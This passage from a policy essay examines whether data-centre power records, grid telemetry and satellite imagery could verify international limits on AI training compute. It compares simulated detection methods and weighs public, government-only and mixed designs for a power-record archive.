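A meter on the cable entering a data centre would be less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this idea on simulated records. Their program divides five minutes of data into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency in each piece. It then looks for a frequency that stands out throughout, even if it drifts, by finding the path with the highest score:

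V = (1/N) × [sum of L − sum of J]

N is the number of pieces, L is the logarithm of how far the signal at the chosen frequency rises above the typical level in its piece, and J is a penalty for each jump in frequency between one piece and the next. Training produces a slowly drifting line, which gets a high score. Inference produces scattered peaks, and the jumps between them lower the score of any path that links them. Astronomers use similar programs to search for gravitational waves.

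The program detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A day contains 288 five-minute records, so a site that only served users would still set off about three false alarms a day. The team reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days by combining each day's evidence.

The meter must take at least two readings a second, and each reading may average over no more than half a second. For a cycle of frequency f and an averaging time τ, the share of the swing that survives is:

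|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

If a site's power draw rises and falls once per second, averaging over half a second preserves 64 percent of the swing, and averaging over a full second removes it. Hourly or yearly figures therefore show how much energy the site used but not these swings.

These results come from a model because the owners of large data centres keep their power records private. The program also detects any steady cycle, whatever its cause. Kimpson and colleagues list repetitive non-AI calculations, inference in large batches and the chips' own power controllers as possible sources of false alarms.

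*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review that is not yet peer-reviewed, describes a year of grid measurements by Dominion, a utility in Virginia. The measurements showed an oscillation of about 0.40 cycles per second, which engineers first mistook for a grid stability problem and later attributed to data-centre workloads. That frequency doesn't prove that the work was training, because the power controller of a single Nvidia A100 can produce a similar one. Kimpson and colleagues measured it at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second, though they expect it to be relatively weaker in a large cluster.

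Dominion also recorded a faster oscillation, at nearly 15 cycles per second, that lasted about two hours. The data centre's owner confirmed that its backup power equipment had caused the oscillation. Even with good records, an outsider may need the owner's help to explain a signal. Cheerla adds that a drop in computing and a switch to backup power can look the same on a grid meter.

The instruments that utilities use for this work report 30 or 60 times a second, far more often than Kimpson and colleagues require, so some utilities may already have suitable records of individual sites. But grid operators want data centres to smooth their power swings. Southern Company, a US utility, limits swings to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second. A battery installed to meet such a limit could also hide the rhythm of training from a meter outside the site.

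Training spread over several smaller sites leaves weaker external evidence at each one. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, propose looking for swings that occur at several substations together. If N substations vary equally and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their index is:

(1 + (N − 1) × ρ) / N

For three substations, the measure increases from 0.33 when their loads are unrelated to 1 when they rise and fall together. The method worked on a simulated grid with three data centres.

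The two simulations differ on what a power meter would record. Chaudhary and colleagues describe power spikes during the exchange of results, in episodes of 10 to 30 seconds, and use one reading a second. Ko and Zhu's model has a drop in power about once a second, which would not show up at one reading a second. Only records from real sites, labelled with the work the sites were doing, can show which description is right.

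| Position of the sensor | Data | Result | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamped to one chip's power cables | Real, one H200 | 97 percent accuracy for three kinds of work | Inspectors with physical access |
| Built into the chip | Real, nine types of chip | 98.2 percent accuracy for training against other work | The operator, or a verifier with tamper-proof counters |
| Site's power supply | Simulated | At least 96 percent of undisguised training detected | A utility or an inspector |
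| Several substations | Simulated | Synchronised loads distinguished from unrelated ones | Grid operators |

### How much computing a power record can hide

Even a perfect power record gives only a rough measure of how much computing took place. The energy that a site uses is:

energy = (operations × energy per operation) + overhead

An analyst who knows only the total energy used cannot calculate the number of operations, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. An A100 chip can do 19.5 trillion operations a second in one format and 624 trillion in another.

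Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work this uncertainty could conceal, as a share of what the chips could do at full speed in the declared format. The table applies their A100 results to the 45 MW example from the previous section. Its 32,000 chips could do about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at full speed.

| What the verifier knows | Work that could go unnoticed | Operations at the 45 MW site |
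|---|---|---|
| Power only, worst case | 116 percent of capacity | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| Power only, lower estimate | 41 percent | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Power plus the most extensive access considered | 5.9 percent | 1.5 × 10^25 |

The worst case exceeds 100 percent because hidden work could use a faster number format than the declared work. Other chips will give different figures, but the example shows how weak the limit is. A limit based on power alone could leave room for a whole hidden run of 10^26 operations, and even the best case leaves room for one above the EU's 10^25 threshold.

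Seismologists face a similar problem with decoupling, but a nuclear tester has to dig a cavity to do it, while a data-centre operator can change a number format in software.

### Why the scale keeps moving

The relation between seismic magnitude and explosive yield at a test site doesn't change over time, so a better estimate of that relation also improves yield estimates for old explosions. The relation between electrical power and what an AI model can do changes every year. By the estimates in the previous section, the power needed for a given number of operations falls by a factor of about 1.6 a year, and the power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 4.8 a year.

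*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the practical limit for detecting data centres by satellite at about 10 MW. Below that size, their cooling equipment looks increasingly like that of hospitals, hotels and offices. This figure is based on one open test, in which a program recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed four smaller ones.

If a run needs P megawatts today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, it will drop below 10 MW after this many years:

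ln(P / 10) / ln(g)

| Power needed today | Same number of operations (g = 1.6) | Same ability (g = 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 MW | 3.2 years | 1.0 years |
| 240 MW | 6.8 years | 2.0 years |
| 580 MW | 8.6 years | 2.6 years |

The calculation suggests that if the trends continue and each run still takes 90 days, a limit on operations would stay visible from outside for several years, but a limit on ability would not. An archive would also have to record which chips a site used and when, because an owner can replace them without changing the building or its power supply.

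The choice of limit matters just as much. Koopmanschap and Barten found that four proposed agreements would cap training at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. On the hardware in the 45 MW example, a 90-day run would need about 0.45 MW at the lowest limit and 450 MW at the highest. Satellite images could help enforce the highest limit but would be nearly useless for the lowest.

Even an exact count of operations would not show whether a model was dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently. AI has no equivalent measurement that would reveal harm before it happens.

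### What the proposals keep confidential

Recent proposals give open sources a minor role. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into checking declared computing and searching for undeclared computing. They set out six main methods: security features in chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They treat open information only as a supplement to these.

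Most of the stronger evidence would be confidential. For example, a verifier might rerun part of a declared training job in a data centre that both sides trust, but would need the developer's code and data to do so. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could prove particular facts about a job without revealing the code or data directly. Baker and colleagues say many of these technologies do not yet exist or have not been thoroughly tested.

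Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focus more on supervising known data centres than on tracking new chips or finding hidden sites. Seven include on-site inspectors and six include satellite surveillance, but the comparison lists no public archive. The emphasis is understandable because inspectors can learn far more than outsiders about a known site, but it does little to help people outside government check what the inspectors report.

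Open sources are most useful for finding undeclared sites, but their coverage is incomplete. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced about 78 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but only 15 percent to a location. Epoch later estimated, on a different basis, that its database covered 45 percent of computing capacity. By either estimate, Epoch had not located most of the world's AI computing.

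### A fully public archive

The closest equivalent to an open seismic archive would publish each data centre's power records. It would also need to describe each meter, its position and averaging time, and the chips whose power it measures, as a seismic archive describes each instrument. Anyone could then repeat an analysis or apply a better method to old records.

This would expose much more than a seismogram does. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the structure of AI models, and even their parameters, from physical signals. Those attacks required sensors near the chips, and a record for a whole site would blend the signals from thousands of chips. But a competitor could still learn from it when a company had started a large run and whether the run had stopped early.

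Physical security is easier to manage. The locations of many large sites are already public, but an attacker could use a live record to see when a site was running on backup power. Publishing the data a month late would remove most of that risk and would hardly weaken verification, since large runs often last for months.

National security is the hardest obstacle, because a government is unlikely to publish the power records of computers used for weapons research or intelligence. If it could exempt those sites, the archive would be least complete where outsiders might have the most reason to look.

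A university consortium or an independent research organisation could host such an archive, with money from science agencies or foundations. There is a precedent for starting without government money, since private foundations paid for much of the American work on the seismic stations near Semipalatinsk in 1986. Epoch AI already publishes estimates and images of individual sites, but measured power records would have to come from the sites' owners or utilities.

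### A body that reports only to governments

The opposite design would follow the treaty data in Vienna. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would create a technical body that passes all its information to the United States and China. Each country would use it alongside its own intelligence to judge whether others were complying. Member states would presumably fund and host such a body, as they do the CTBTO.

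Such a body could hold chip records, code and inspection reports that no company would publish. It might also persuade governments to declare sites they would keep out of a public archive. But if the United States and China disagreed about a suspected training run, scientists elsewhere would have only the two governments' statements to compare. The two governments might also agree to say nothing. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate information and power, and a body that served two governments would be especially prone to this.

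### A mixed system

A mixed system would publish facts about each site and restrict records of what its chips were doing. The public part could include the site's location, its number and type of chips, and its daily energy use. Inspectors would keep the chip logs, code and more frequent power readings.

Daily energy totals are a useful compromise because they show how much energy a site used but not the one-second rhythm that helps to identify training. Outsiders could check a claim that a site was idle or too small for a large run, but not a claim that it had only served users. Companies would still reveal how heavily they used their chips, so they might insist on weekly or monthly totals. Monthly totals would show a 90-day run at an otherwise idle site, but not at one that was always busy.

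To make the restricted part easier to trust, the inspectors could publish their software and let laboratories from rival countries analyse the same records separately. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of each record when they receive it, so that anyone who later obtained the record could tell whether it had changed. The methods are already fairly open. Gargiulo and Kulp have released 1,610 recordings, including some of disguised training, and Kimpson has released his data.

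An independent organisation could run the public archive while a treaty body held the restricted records. Without a treaty, a national regulator could hold them, though other countries would have less reason to trust it. Baker and colleagues suggest government AI institutes, philanthropists and the US defence research agency DARPA as funders for the underlying research. AI companies could contribute through a fee, but they should not control what the archive publishes.

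Electricity regulation might provide steadier support. In July 2026 about 3,800 MW of data-centre load switched to backup power after a single fault on the grid serving Virginia. Grid operators now ask data centres for models of how the centres respond to faults, but Cheerla found that none of the procedures he examined compared those models with measurements. If regulators required that comparison, utilities would have their own reason to install and maintain good recorders. Earthquake research has similarly supported open seismic stations, whether or not anyone was testing nuclear weapons.

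| Design | What outsiders could check | Possible host and funder | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully public | Size, energy use and perhaps the type of work | University consortium or research organisation; science agencies or foundations | Public site estimates, images and laboratory recordings |
| Governments only | Official statements, against separate public evidence | Treaty body; member states | A draft treaty |
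| Mixed | Size and energy use, but not the type of work | Independent archive and a treaty body or regulator; public money, foundations or fees | Public site estimates and confidential EU reports, with no common system linking them |

Both the public and mixed designs depend on owners or utilities to supply power records, and a secret site would supply none. A seismic network can find an event and help identify it, but for AI computing, analysts would still need satellite images, chip tracking and informants to find sites missing from the archive.

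The archive could begin with a calibration experiment at a site whose owner volunteers. The owner would run training, inference and scientific computing at published times while an independent meter recorded the electricity supply. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on several chips with an external meter but do not yet have the equipment. A published record from a large site would let other researchers test the simulated results, much as chemical explosions of known size helped seismologists calibrate their stations in Kazakhstan.
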